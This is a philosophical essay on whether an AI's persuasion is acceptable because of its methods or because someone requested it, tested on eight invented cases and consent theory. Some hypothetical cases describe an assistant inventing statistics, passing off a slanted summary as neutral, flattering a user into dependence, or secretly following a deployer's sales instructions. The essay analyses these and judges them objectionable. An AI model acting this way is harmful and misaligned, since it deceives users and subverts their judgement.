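# Does it matter more how an AI persuades, or whether anyone asked it to?

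## The question and eight test cases

The ethics of influence is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with which ways of changing another person's mind or conduct are acceptable, and what is wrong with the rest. Its usual examples are salesmen, doctors and politicians, but AI assistants now raise the same questions on a very large scale. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that hundreds of millions of people encounter AI-generated content every day, and that in experiments AI systems are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's views. In one experiment they cite, conversation with an AI system shifted people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversation with another person. There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory.

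In one case, called Requested Brief, a user asks an AI assistant for the strongest one-sided case for rent control, a legal limit on what landlords may charge. The assistant writes a page in which every claim is true but leaves out the opposing evidence. Few people would object, since debating coaches and barristers do this sort of work for a living. In another case, called Slanted Summary, a user asks for a neutral summary of the debate over rent control and gets the same page. Here something has gone wrong, even though the text is identical.

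One obvious explanation is that the first user asked for advocacy and the second did not. Developers' written rules for their assistants often make roughly this distinction; OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, for example, encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". Another explanation is that the second user received the page under a false description, which might be the whole problem. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes a similar case in which a philosopher gives a heavily slanted summary of the arguments for and against a favoured view while claiming simply to set out the facts. McKenna allows that this philosopher may even be engaging in rational persuasion, but still describes the philosopher as "clearly being manipulative, perhaps even deceptive". That judgment depends on the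 false claim to neutrality, not on whether anyone asked for persuasion.

### The basic terms

Influence is anything one party does that changes what another believes, wants, feels or does. A teacher who proves a theorem influences the class, and so does a shop whose slow music keeps customers browsing. The target is the person whose mind or behavior is to change.

Coercion is the bluntest kind. The philosopher Kiener defines it in *Coercion* as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Force moves the body directly, as when one person pushes another to the floor, while a threat works through the victim's own choice. A robber who says "Your money or your life" makes handing over the wallet the only way to stay alive. Philosophers disagree about borderline cases, such as whether an offer can coerce someone who has no tolerable alternative, but none of the eight test cases is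 close to borderline.

Rational persuasion is influence that works by giving the target reasons to assess. A friend who wants to leave the party early, and who produces the timetable to show that the last bus goes at eleven, is persuading rationally. McKenna takes over a stricter definition from the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, on which A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if four conditions hold:

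1. A brings it about that B adopts the attitude.
2. A does so only by giving B reasons for adopting it.
3. B adopts it because B recognises at least some of those reasons.
4. A intends all of this.

The third condition excludes accidental changes of mind. If someone hears a case for higher taxes but is later convinced by quite different reasons he finds in books, the original speaker has not rationally persuaded him. The definition's omissions matter more for the rent-control pair. It does not require that B asked for the reasons or that A's selection of them is balanced, so a slanted summary can count as rational persuasion and still seem underhanded.

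Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually find objectionable. Its exact definition is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) begins with ten tactics that a man named Irving might try on a woman named Tonya after his arguments fail. He might make her feel guilty about her choice, nag her, threaten to sulk, or undermine her trust in her own judgement until she relies on his. Most people would recognise the guilt trip as manipulation without a theory. But nobody minds many other kinds of influence that fall between coercion and rational persuasion. A candidate who wears a good suit to a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes hardly justify, yet calling the suit manipulative would be odd.

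The remaining two terms concern requests. Solicitation is a request for an influence, made by the target unless stated otherwise, as when a chess player asks a stronger friend to talk her out of her favourite opening. Steering is moving a target towards a view or choice that they did not ask to be moved towards, as when a diner asks what the soup is and the waiter talks him into the lobster. Steering need not be manipulative. The waiter may have said only, and truthfully, that the lobster is fresh and cheap today.

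### Two questions about manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions that a theory of manipulation should answer. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. A person can be certain that an influence is manipulative but unsure whether it is wrong. For example, a daughter who uses guilt to stop her father driving home drunk is manipulating him, and many people would approve. AI researchers have begun to use the same division. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a paper on emotional manipulation by chatbots, classifies a conversation first by whether it contains manipulation, then by whether that manipulation is wrong.

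The answers still constrain each other. Suppose that manipulation means every influence except coercion and rational persuasion, and that it is always wrong. Then no influence except rational persuasion is ever legitimate, and the man in the good suit is doing something wrong. Few philosophers accept this. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to defining manipulation as wrongful influence, which would settle the evaluation question by definition. He argues that moral argument should point to facts about a situation that give reasons to condemn it. An instruction to an AI system not to manipulate anyone would also give it no guidance if "manipulate" meant only "influence wrongly".

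Views differ on how wrong manipulation is. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. On an absolute view, manipulation is always wrong, so Irving acts wrongly even though he saves the city. On the more common view, manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect and needs a justification, but may be right on balance. Here, saving lives justifies it. The manipulation still counts against what Irving did, so if he could have got the same answer by honest argument, he should have.

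A weaker position holds that there is only a presumption against manipulation. When something defeats that presumption, the manipulation is not wrong at all, and Irving has no moral reason to look for a gentler method. The philosopher Marcia Baron has defended a view that combines the two positions. On her view, there is nothing wrong with misdirection on a football pitch or a play that works on the audience's feelings. Other manipulation is pro tanto wrong, though there may be an adequate excuse for it.

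*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, adopts the pro tanto view for AI. It distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. On this account, manipulation always does process harm because it tries to subvert the target's deliberation. Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the resulting belief or action is bad for the target. The basic wrong therefore lies in the method of influence, and it remains even if the target ends up better off.

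### Four candidate criteria

Definitions of manipulation written for AI research tend to combine several suspect features. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities in how people make judgements, and adds that it often hides the influencer's intentions and bypasses deliberate scrutiny. *The Hidden Puppet Master* also includes consent, since its manipulator pursues an undisclosed objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. Such definitions may be good enough for a laboratory that wants to recognise clear examples, such as the typical online fraudster, who has all of these features. They are little help in hard cases, which have only some of them. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Part of the reason may be that they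 give different weight to different features.

Taken apart, the package yields four criteria, each of which can stand alone.

- Request: an influence is legitimate if its target asked for it, and suspect if the target did not.
- Use of reasons: an influence is legitimate if it works through the target's own assessment of reasons.
- Openness of aim: an influence is legitimate if the target knows, or could easily find out, what the influencer is trying to bring about.
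- Exploitation of weakness: an influence is objectionable if it works because of a known flaw or weakness in how the target judges.

The request criterion concerns whether anyone invited the influence, while the other three concern how the influence works. A family of philosophical theories supports each of those three.

### The cases

Eight short cases show where the criteria differ. In the table, "who asked" means who asked for the influence that took place, so a request for something else does not count.

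| Case | Who asked | Means | Was the aim open? | Likely judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested Brief: a user wants the strongest one-sided case for rent control and gets it | The target | True claims, all on one side | Yes | Acceptable |
| Slanted Summary: a user wants a neutral summary and gets the same text | Nobody; the target asked for a neutral summary | The same true claims | No | Objectionable |
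| Quit Coach: a smoker wants an assistant to make him stop, and chooses the methods | The target | Fear, flattery and guilt | Yes | Acceptable, perhaps with some unease |
| Unasked Warning: an assistant volunteers proof that a user's cleaning plan rests on a dangerous false belief | Nobody | Proof | Yes | Acceptable, perhaps even a duty |
| Invented Statistics: a user wants an assistant to argue her out of a view, and it succeeds | The target, who asked for argument | Made-up figures | Yes, though the fabrication was hidden | Objectionable |
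| Unwelcome Arguments: a user says she does not want to discuss eating meat, and the assistant carries on | Nobody; the target had refused | Sound arguments | Yes | Objectionable |
| Announced Push: an assistant says it will use a user's fear of missing out to win her support for a policy, then does so | Nobody | Fear of missing out | Yes | Objectionable |
| Letter to a Mother: a son wants a letter that will change his mother's vote | The son, who is not the target | Her loneliness | To the son, yes; to the mother, in part at best | Objectionable |

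All eight cases are invented and deliberately spare. An earlier version of Unwelcome Arguments appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where someone keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made clear that she doesn't want them. The entry treats this as too much influence but not as manipulation. If that is right, influence can be objectionable without being manipulative, and a criterion could identify one well and the other badly.

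Letter to a Mother requires a further distinction between the requester, who asks for the influence, and the target, who is to be influenced. They are usually the same person, but here the son asks for a letter to change his mother's vote. A rule based only on whether somebody asked would treat his letter like the smoker's coaching.

The last column is a guess at most readers' first reaction and is open to revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the usual procedure in ethics, which John Rawls named. One works back and forth between judgements about particular cases and the principles that seem to govern them, and may revise either. If a criterion fits seven of the cases and has a good rationale, that is some reason to reconsider the eighth. Readers may well reconsider Quit Coach, because a smoker who asked in January to be made to feel guilty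 may feel differently about it by March. A reader who thinks eating meat is a grave wrong may likewise come to see the assistant's persistence as no worse than rude.

### Comparing cases in pairs

It is seldom clear from a single case which feature is responsible for a judgement, so philosophers build pairs of cases that differ in only one feature. The best-known pair, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, comes from James Rachels in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his own young cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought the two men equally bad and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

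Some pairs of cases hold the means fixed and vary the request. Requested Brief and Slanted Summary use exactly the same words, and Quit Coach and Announced Push both openly play on fear. In each pair, the likely judgement changes with the request. Other pairs hold the request fixed and vary the means. The users in Requested Brief and Invented Statistics both asked for a one-sided argument, but one received true claims and the other made-up figures. Nobody asked for the influence in Unasked Warning or Announced Push, yet the first seems fine and the second does not. On first reactions, both the means and the request appear to matter, and neither settles the judgement by itself.

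Pairs of this kind can differ in more than the one feature they are meant to test. Scott Hill objects that Rachels's cases are not properly matched, because Jones could choose between killing the boy and letting him die, whereas Smith did not have the option of merely letting him die. The rent-control pair has a similar defect, because the version without the request also leaves the aim undisclosed. A third version would help separate the two features. In it, the user asks for a neutral summary and the assistant supplies the one-sided page under the heading "The case for rent control". She does not get what she wanted, but the assistant has not misled her about what she is reading. Quit Coach and Announced Push are better matched on openness but worse matched on purpose, since the smoker already wants to stop, while the other user may not want to support the policy.

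Two cases with the same verdict may still differ morally. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equivalent, and tests this by asking whether it would be permissible to kill the culprit if that would bring the child back to life. She answers yes for Smith and no for Jones. A similar test can be applied to Requested Brief and Quit Coach, both of which the table lists as acceptable. Suppose plain facts about lung disease would work just as well on the smoker as guilt. Anyone who thinks the assistant should then use the facts, for moral reasons and not merely because facts are more pleasant, still thinks the guilt is pro tanto wrong. On that view, the smoker's request outweighs the objection to guilt but doesn't remove it.

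Shelly Kagan's deeper criticism is that even a perfectly matched pair of cases shows only what a feature does in that pair. Generalising from it assumes that each feature adds or subtracts the same moral weight wherever it occurs, and Kagan asks why moral features should add up in this way when they might, for example, multiply. Kamm also holds that a feature's effect can vary with context. Requests are a plausible example, since a smoker's request may do a great deal to excuse guilt and flattery, while a user's request for argument does nothing to excuse false figures. If so, a request has no general moral weight, and comparing Requested Brief with Slanted Summary could at most show how much a request matters when the claims are true.

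## What a request permits

A request to be influenced is a kind of consent, or something close to it. Philosophers who write about consent mostly discuss sex, surgery and medical research, but the basic idea applies more widely. Dougherty, in *Consent*, describes permissive consent as consent that releases people from duties. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, give the example of pierced ears. A stranger who pushes a needle through a woman's earlobe assaults her, but if she asked him to, she waived her right against that particular interference and he does not wrong her. The request criterion applies this model to influence. If a coach ordinarily has a duty not to guilt-trip a smoker, the smoker may release him from it by asking him to do so.

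The comparison with surgery is imperfect because a patient agrees to an operation the surgeon has described, while someone who makes a request usually names a result and leaves the method to somebody else. "Get me to stop smoking" is good evidence that the speaker wants to stop, but poor evidence of which methods he would accept.

### The scope of a request

All consent has limits. In Neil Manson's example in *The Scope of Consent*, a woman who lets one person into her home does not also let in someone else, or allow the first person to kiss her. Dougherty explains in *The Permissive Intention Principle* that such limits matter because controlling whether we consent has little value unless we also control what we consent to.

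A request for influence gives permission only to the party who was asked. The smoker in Quit Coach made his request to an assistant, so his health insurer may not start sending him frightening letters. The request also permits only a particular change of mind. In Requested Brief, the user may only want to see the case for rent control, perhaps because she has to answer it in a debate. An assistant that kept trying to persuade her until she believed the case would be doing something she never asked for.

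Means and duration are usually vaguer. Few people list the methods they will accept, and fewer give an end date. Bromwich and Millum, setting out Dougherty's view, note that the intentions behind consent are both restrictive and extensive. The woman with the unpierced ears permits a piercing gun or a hollow needle without having thought about either, but she does not permit a dirty one, even if she did not specify a clean one. The smoker likewise permits many sentences he could not have predicted, but not a forged letter from his doctor. People can ordinarily withdraw their consent whenever they like. The same seems true of a request to be influenced, unless someone asks for an influence that will continue over his own later objections.

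### The argument from waiver

The best case for the request criterion has three premises and a conclusion.

1. What is objectionable about manipulation is that it interferes with the target's control of their own mind.
2. This protection belongs to the target, who may waive it.
3. A request for an influence waives it.
4. So a requested influence does not wrong its target in that way.

The first premise draws on a common idea of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy as governing oneself, guided by considerations and desires that are one's own and not simply imposed from outside. If manipulation is bad because someone else governs the target, it matters a great deal whether the target invited them to.

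The conclusion is that a request can remove at least part of the wrong of manipulation, not just outweigh it. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, borrows this distinction from the theory of knowledge. A rebutting defeater only outweighs a moral objection, so someone who tells a justified lie may still owe an apology. An undercutting defeater removes some or all of the objection. Marshall mainly discusses the disrespect in unrequested political persuasion, but thinks that fully informed, rational consent is plausibly an undercutting defeater. If a person understands what might happen and agrees to be persuaded by any means possible, even underhanded rhetorical tricks may be permissible.

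Whether someone is owed an apology is a rough practical test. A smoker who chose to be persuaded through guilt, and felt about as much of it as he expected, has no obvious claim to one. But Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, points out that the police owe no apology to a hostage-taker for locking him up, and it doesn't follow that locking people up needs no special justification. Similarly, the smoker's lack of a complaint suggests that guilt was all right in his case, but not that anyone may use it on anyone.

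A requested influence could still be objectionable because it harms its target or a third party. The waiver removes only the objection about control, and only if all three premises hold.

### Buss on autonomy and manipulation

Sarah Buss's *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005) attacks the first premise. Buss argues that the obligation not to manipulate or deceive people has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. First, she observes that manipulation leaves its victim able to choose and usually relies on that ability, because the manipulator wants the victim to choose a certain thing. Second, she denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation. Her main example is courtship, with its feigned indifference, moonlit walks and carefully chosen poetry. Early romance, she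 writes, "is too fragile to withstand complete straightforwardness", and a life without any manipulation would probably have much less love in it.

Defenders of autonomy can answer both parts. Autonomy may require more than the ability to choose. A person with false beliefs about how to reach her goals still makes choices, but she is less able to achieve those goals, and it is reasonable to count that as a loss of autonomy. Defenders can also agree that an autonomous person would accept moonlight and poetry in a romance, and deny that these are wrongful manipulation. Eric Cave's *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* begins with a more troubling case. A pickup artist asks an uninterested waitress questions that revive remembered feelings of attraction, then uses a supposedly hypnotic technique to attach those feelings to his own gestures and touches. It is hard to believe that she would have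 welcomed this if she had understood it.

Buss distinguishes good seductions from bad ones by reciprocity. As Marshall reports her view, manipulation between lovers can be harmless if they treat each other as equals, but objectionable when the seducer treats the other person as "a character in his plot". This limits how far the example extends. Patricia Greenspan suggests that autonomy is a less central concern in small-scale personal relationships, so courtship may be a poor guide to dealings between strangers, or between a company's assistant and the public. Marshall allows that two people with comparable training in persuasion could agree to use every trick they know on each other without disrespect, but a user and an AI assistant are seldom so evenly matched.

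Buss's argument both supports and weakens the request criterion. If an autonomous person can welcome some manipulation, the second premise is more plausible, because people do have reasons to waive the protection. Tillman (2025), in *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*, makes a similar observation about seduction, that people strive for full control of their desires and emotions but also take great pleasure in giving it up. People who buy tickets to horror films do the same. But nobody in Buss's examples makes a request, and asking someone to feign indifference, for example, would ruin the effect. If the moonlit walk is legitimate, then an influence can work on feelings without an invitation and still be innocent.

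Sophie Gibert has a different view of what a request would have to waive. According to Parmer, she holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right of the target's, and that there is no separate right against manipulation. In one of her examples, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. On Gibert's view, Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, since Gibert has no general theory of which rights of this kind people have. The objection is fair, but Gibert's approach is attractive for thinking about requests because, if manipulation infringes several rights, a person can waive one and keep the rest. The smoker could agree to be made to feel guilty without agreeing to be lied to.

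The second premise also has a limit. John Stuart Mill thought nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. A request to be made permanently unable to reconsider a belief would raise the same problem. None of the eight test cases is nearly that extreme, and the premise seems safe for ordinary requests. The third premise is more problematic.

### Aims and means

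The user in Invented Statistics asked an AI to change her mind, and it did so using made-up figures. She plainly has a complaint, so a request for a result doesn't permit every way of producing it.

One explanation is that her request never covered the figures, much as a request for pierced ears does not cover a dirty needle. Bromwich and Millum's account of how deception invalidates consent adds to this explanation. In their example, Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn, who worries about refugees. She tells him she is collecting for refugee children and keeps the money. She knows he would refuse if he knew the truth, and her lie controls his decision as surely as a threat would, so his consent is invalid. In Invented Statistics, by contrast, the user made her request before the deception. But she keeps weighing the figures only because she thinks they are real, and by fabricating them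 the assistant settles a question she meant to settle herself.

This account also separates fabrication from honest error. Courtney agrees to store Candace's antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. On Dougherty's theory, her consent is invalid, though Candace is blameless. Bromwich and Millum find this implausible and think the consent is valid, because Candace knew no more than Courtney and so was in no position to control her decision. An assistant resembles Candace when it cites a respectable survey that its publisher later withdraws. The comparison fails when an assistant generates a percentage with no source, even if nobody intended to deceive, because its developer is far better placed than the user to know that this happens and to prevent it.

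Marshall's phrase "by any means possible" suggests that a request could cover false figures, if the user really meant it. But once she has authorised invention, she has reason to distrust every number she reads, so the figures may no longer persuade her. More fundamentally, a person who asks someone to argue her out of a view normally wants to give it up only if it is mistaken. Her request therefore carries an unspoken condition that the argument should bear on the truth, and made-up figures don't meet that condition, however persuasive they are.

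The smoker's request has no such condition. He already believes that he should stop and needs help doing it, not more evidence about lungs. He can sensibly ask for fear, flattery and guilt, and because he chose them himself, his request covers non-rational means about as clearly as any request could. It probably covers guilt about his daughter's asthma, if she has asthma, but it doesn't cover telling her that he has failed again, because that would use another person's feelings and he never mentioned her. The aim of a request therefore helps determine which means are acceptable. Someone who wants help carrying out a settled decision can accept methods that would be absurd for someone still deciding.

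### Whether a request can be informed

Marshall's strong claim was about fully informed consent, which people who ask to be persuaded seldom give. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich state the ordinary requirement that a person who gives consent must understand what she is authorising. But nobody can fully understand an argument she has not yet heard. If she knew exactly which considerations would change her mind, and found them convincing, they would already have changed it.

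Taken strictly, this would rule out consent to a philosophy class. A patient who agrees to exploratory surgery doesn't know what the surgeon will find either, but we don't usually think her consent is worthless. She knows the kind of thing that will happen and the main risks. Someone who asks for the best case against her view can't foresee which true claims she will hear, but she can know as much as the patient does if she can expect the claims to be true and can end the conversation when she likes.

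Someone who asks to be persuaded can foresee the arguments more easily than the consequences of changing their mind. Marshall imagines a man at a public booth with a sign saying that the moon landing was a hoax and inviting passers-by to change his mind. A skilled persuader sits down and takes his whole worldview apart, ignoring the signs that this is devastating him. Marshall thinks the persuader may be guilty of insensitivity even though the man consented. People often hold on to beliefs partly because the beliefs connect them to friends or support their view of themselves, and the man may not have realised that he was putting his friendships and self-image at risk.

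A second example concerns action. A man who is an aggressive driver and a white supremacist plans to drive 200 miles to a racist convention, and invites his liberal cousin to try to stop him. The only non-violent way to do so is to hide his keys for the weekend. Marshall doubts that the invitation and the harm the trip might do are together enough to justify hiding them, and thinks a cousin who did so might owe an apology. Open-ended invitations permit less than they seem to, because people often say "try and stop me" as a boast and "change my mind" when they want to win an argument.

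A persuader can still use such invitations sensibly by treating consent as something that continues through the conversation. The persuader at the booth cannot know at the start how much the man has staked on the moon landing. Ten minutes in, he can see it, perhaps better than the man can. He is then no longer like Candace with her skis, and he ought to slow down or ask whether the man wants to go on.

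Some techniques do not allow even this much. Marshall discusses canvassers who reduce prejudice by exchanging personal stories with voters in a friendly, non-judgmental way. Voters give some consent by agreeing to talk, but the method depends on their not feeling judged or manipulated. Fully informed consent would undermine it, because voters would learn that the canvasser has trained in a technique for lowering their defences. Guilt, by contrast, often works on people who know exactly what is happening, which is one reason why Quit Coach is a comparatively easy case for the request criterion.

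### Requests that earlier influence produced

A request might also fail to permit persuasion because of how it came about. Suppose an assistant flatters a user for a month and encourages her to distrust her friends' opinions, and she then writes, "Just tell me what to think about the election". In a way she means it, but few people would think her request is enough to permit the assistant to do so.

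Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, describe a subtler case. Cordula uses an app called Breakthrough, whose designer wants to free people from social convention. The app reminds her of her goals, points out where other people's expectations have shaped them, and prompts her to reconsider. She wants all this. In time she drops several old friends, whose company now seems merely conventional to her, and trains for a triathlon. On reflection, she approves of the change. Klenk and Hancock think the app seems to manipulate her even though she is autonomous according to the leading theories, so manipulation need not involve a loss of autonomy.

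The verdict on Cordula is open to doubt. Klenk and Hancock themselves speak of a "nagging sense" that she has given up too much, while some readers will see only a woman who has taken up running. Their more general point is stronger. One can always ask how a person came to endorse something, then how she came to her grounds for endorsing it, and so on without end, and manipulation could enter at any step. The same is true of requests. The smoker may have asked for help because an advertisement frightened him, and a criterion that allowed only requests with no questionable influence in their history would rule out every request.

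Under a more workable rule, a request's validity would depend on what the influencer did to get it. Yadira could not rely on Dashawn's consent because she got it by lying. The flattering assistant cannot rely on the user's request if its own flattery and undermining produced it. The smoker's request is less suspect, since the assistant there had nothing to do with the advertisement. But requests then cannot replace the other criteria, because judging whether a request is valid requires knowing whether the influence that preceded it was legitimate.

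### Ulysses and the midnight smoker

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He begs, and they tighten the ropes. Most readers think the crew did the right thing, even though the same captain gave both orders. Medical ethicists call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract. For example, a psychiatric patient might ask, while well, to be treated during a future episode even if he refuses treatment then.

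The smoker made his request in January. At midnight one night in March, he badly wants a cigarette. The assistant starts to make him feel guilty about his daughter, and he types "stop". If he said nothing in January about later refusals, the assistant should fairly clearly stop, because the January request did not cover making him feel guilty after he objected. Similarly, if a woman asks to have both ears pierced but says "stop" after the first, the piercer should not pierce the second.

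The case is harder if the smoker wrote in January, "Ignore me if I tell you to stop," because he foresaw the midnight message and tried to cancel it in advance. But the assistant still has less reason to ignore him than the crew had to ignore Ulysses. The Sirens' song fully explained Ulysses's begging, so the crew learned nothing from it about what he wanted. A craving distorts the smoker's judgement without wiping it out, and he may have learned since January what two months of guilt are like. Untying Ulysses would have killed him, whereas obeying the smoker would probably lead to one cigarette. The assistant would also be continuing to work on an unwilling man's feelings, while the crew only kept Ulysses where he was.

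For these reasons the midnight request should normally win, even over an explicit earlier instruction. Before it stops, the assistant can remind him once of what he asked for in January and why, since this gives him a reason to consider and leaves the decision with him. The January request would have a stronger claim to be followed if it were better designed. To guard against a brief lapse without committing himself for the whole spring, he might ask for a week of pressure with a fixed end, or specify that he can cancel at any time but that the cancellation takes effect at breakfast.

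The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related case in which nobody asks to be manipulated. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This seems to support her autonomy, yet it would have been better to find an honest way of helping. Massimo Renzo argues that some objection remains because even a manipulator who serves the target's own goals does not treat her as free to choose whether to pursue them. The assistant can answer Renzo in a way Irving could not, because the smoker chose to have his goal enforced when he made his January request. After a valid "stop" from the smoker, the assistant can no longer give that answer.

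Later attitudes do not change what was permissible earlier. Bromwich and Millum argue that regret does not invalidate consent, and that later approval does not repair consent that was defective at the time. If the smoker comes to hate the scheme in March, the assistant's use of guilt in January was still within his request. If the assistant ignores a valid "stop", his gratitude the next morning does not justify it.

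### Requesters who are not the target

The son in Letter to a Mother asked the assistant to influence his mother, but the waiver argument does not justify doing so. The second premise allowed people to waive a protection only over their own minds, and the mind being influenced is his mother's. He cannot consent for her, just as the woman in Manson's example cannot invite guests into her neighbour's house.

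The exceptions are narrow. A parent can ask an assistant to coax a four-year-old into brushing her teeth because parents have some authority over such things, but an adult son has no comparable authority over his mother's vote. If she herself had told him, "I'm undecided, so do try to convince me", she would have invited his arguments, but not an appeal to how rarely he visits.

An assistant may sometimes help one person influence another who hasn't asked for it, as with job applications, wedding speeches and fund-raising appeals. Most people would see nothing wrong if the same son wanted help with a letter telling his mother truthfully why he favours a candidate. His request makes the assistant his helper, and a helper may generally do for him what he may do himself. Whether he may do it depends on the means and on his relationship with his mother, not on his having asked the assistant.

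A deployer is the business or person who builds a product on an AI model and gives the model standing instructions. Its position is much like the son's. If a gym tells its assistant to talk members out of cancelling, the gym is the requester and the member is the target. Unlike the mother, the member has chosen to use the service, and that choice may involve some consent. Marshall mentions Marcia Baron's example of an estate agent's open house, where visitors implicitly consent to some mild manipulation, such as pleasant scents. By the same reasoning, someone who opens a furniture shop's chat window can expect it to praise the sofas, but she has not agreed to let it play on her loneliness or steer her vote.

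A clause in the terms of service would not extend her consent very far, since few users read the terms and consent requires understanding. Her request may also conflict with the deployer's instructions. If she types "Which mattress is best for my back?", she is asking for advice. If the shop has secretly told the assistant to recommend the most expensive one, the assistant only appears to advise her, which hides an instruction that might well have sent her elsewhere had she known about it. This is closer to Yadira's charity collection than to an open house.

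Deployers' requests can be as open-ended as users'. "Reduce cancellations," for example, specifies a result but no method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it more than plausible that an AI system told to influence people will find methods we would call manipulation if a human used them. It describes one proposal that traces the manipulation back to designers who did not take enough care to prevent it, even if they never intended it. The same standard could apply to the gym. Unlike the smoker, who risks only being manipulated himself when he leaves the methods open, the gym puts its members at risk.

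## When unrequested reasons are objectionable

On the use-of-reasons criterion, someone who offers only good reasons does nothing wrong, even if nobody asked for them. Cholbi (2016) finds support for a similar view in some remarks by John Stuart Mill, who ruled out compulsion and control as ways of changing people's behaviour but allowed reasoning, persuading and entreating. Unwelcome Arguments suggests that offering good reasons can still be objectionable. The assistant's arguments against eating meat are sound and its aim is plain, yet most people think it should have stopped when the user said she didn't want the discussion.

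### Tsai's law school case

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can itself be paternalistic. Paternalism is interference with a person's choices for her own good, as when a friend hides a smoker's cigarettes. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, sets out three conditions that Tsai thinks are together enough to make persuasion paternalistic:

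1. The persuader acts out of distrust of the other person's ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good.
2. He conveys this distrust to her, directly or indirectly.
3. He intrudes on her deliberation, so that she cannot engage with the reasons independently, as she must if the decision is to be fully her own.

In Tsai's main example, Claire has just been admitted to several law schools and philosophy PhD programmes, and has a month to choose. Her father, Peter, wants her to choose law and expects her to overlook things that matter. That same evening, he presents her with income statistics, job placement data and testimonials about how each profession treats women. He tells her openly what he hopes for, and nothing she says will change his mind.

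Peter gives Claire relevant evidence and leaves her to assess it. If she chose law because of it, he would meet all four conditions for rational persuasion given earlier. Tsai still thinks she has a complaint. She had a month to look up the statistics, so by producing them that evening, Peter shows he didn't expect her to find them or use them well. She also loses the chance to find out what she would have concluded by herself. Persuasion can also come too late. Once Claire has accepted a place in philosophy and moved cities, figures on lawyers' salaries can do little except make her doubt herself.

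Tsai's third condition is hard to apply because all advice affects deliberation but only some of it intrudes. In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai refers to a person's "sphere of agency", the matters others should leave to her, and argues that a close relationship can make an intervention acceptable that would be wrong from a stranger. People also mind distrust more when it is personal. An official who says Americans need to save more money is less insulting than an in-law who says you do. An AI assistant is at a disadvantage in both respects, because it speaks to one person about her own affairs, as the in-law does, but usually has little of the shared history that might excuse an in-law.

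Two critics think Tsai misidentifies what makes his central case objectionable. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, argues that the case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. Bondy adds that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with a person's inquiry for the sake of what she will know or believe. Galley identifies particular faults in Peter's behaviour. If Peter had thought only that Claire might have missed one article, mentioned it tentatively, and listened to her case for philosophy, he would still have distrusted her slightly and affected her deliberation, but few people would object. Galley concludes that Tsai's conditions come in degrees, and that the example gets its force from features that rational persuasion doesn't need.

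This defends an ideal of persuasion better than it defends the use-of-reasons criterion. Peter does use reasons, so the criterion is incomplete if persuaders must also be brief, tentative and open to correction. Most of the objection would also disappear if Claire had phoned her father and asked him to find everything he could about both careers, because giving her the same statistics that evening would then have been a favour.

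### Persuasion against a person's will

Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion can be objectionable but gives a different reason. Davis reads Tsai as saying that such persuasion is wrong because it undermines the value of the target's life, and argues instead that it is wrong because it is contrary to the target's will. Suppose Claire ignores the statistics from her father, Peter, chooses philosophy for her own reasons and never regrets it. It is hard to see how Peter damaged her life, but if she wanted to think the matter over alone, he still acted against her will.

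Davis's version supports the request criterion more directly than Tsai's does. If Claire asks for arguments, she wills to receive them, so the wrong that Davis describes does not occur. On Tsai's account, her request helps only indirectly, by making Peter's answer less intrusive and by meaning that it need not convey distrust. But Peter might still distrust her, and might still give her so much evidence that she stopped thinking for herself. In that case, having asked would not make her decision any more her own.

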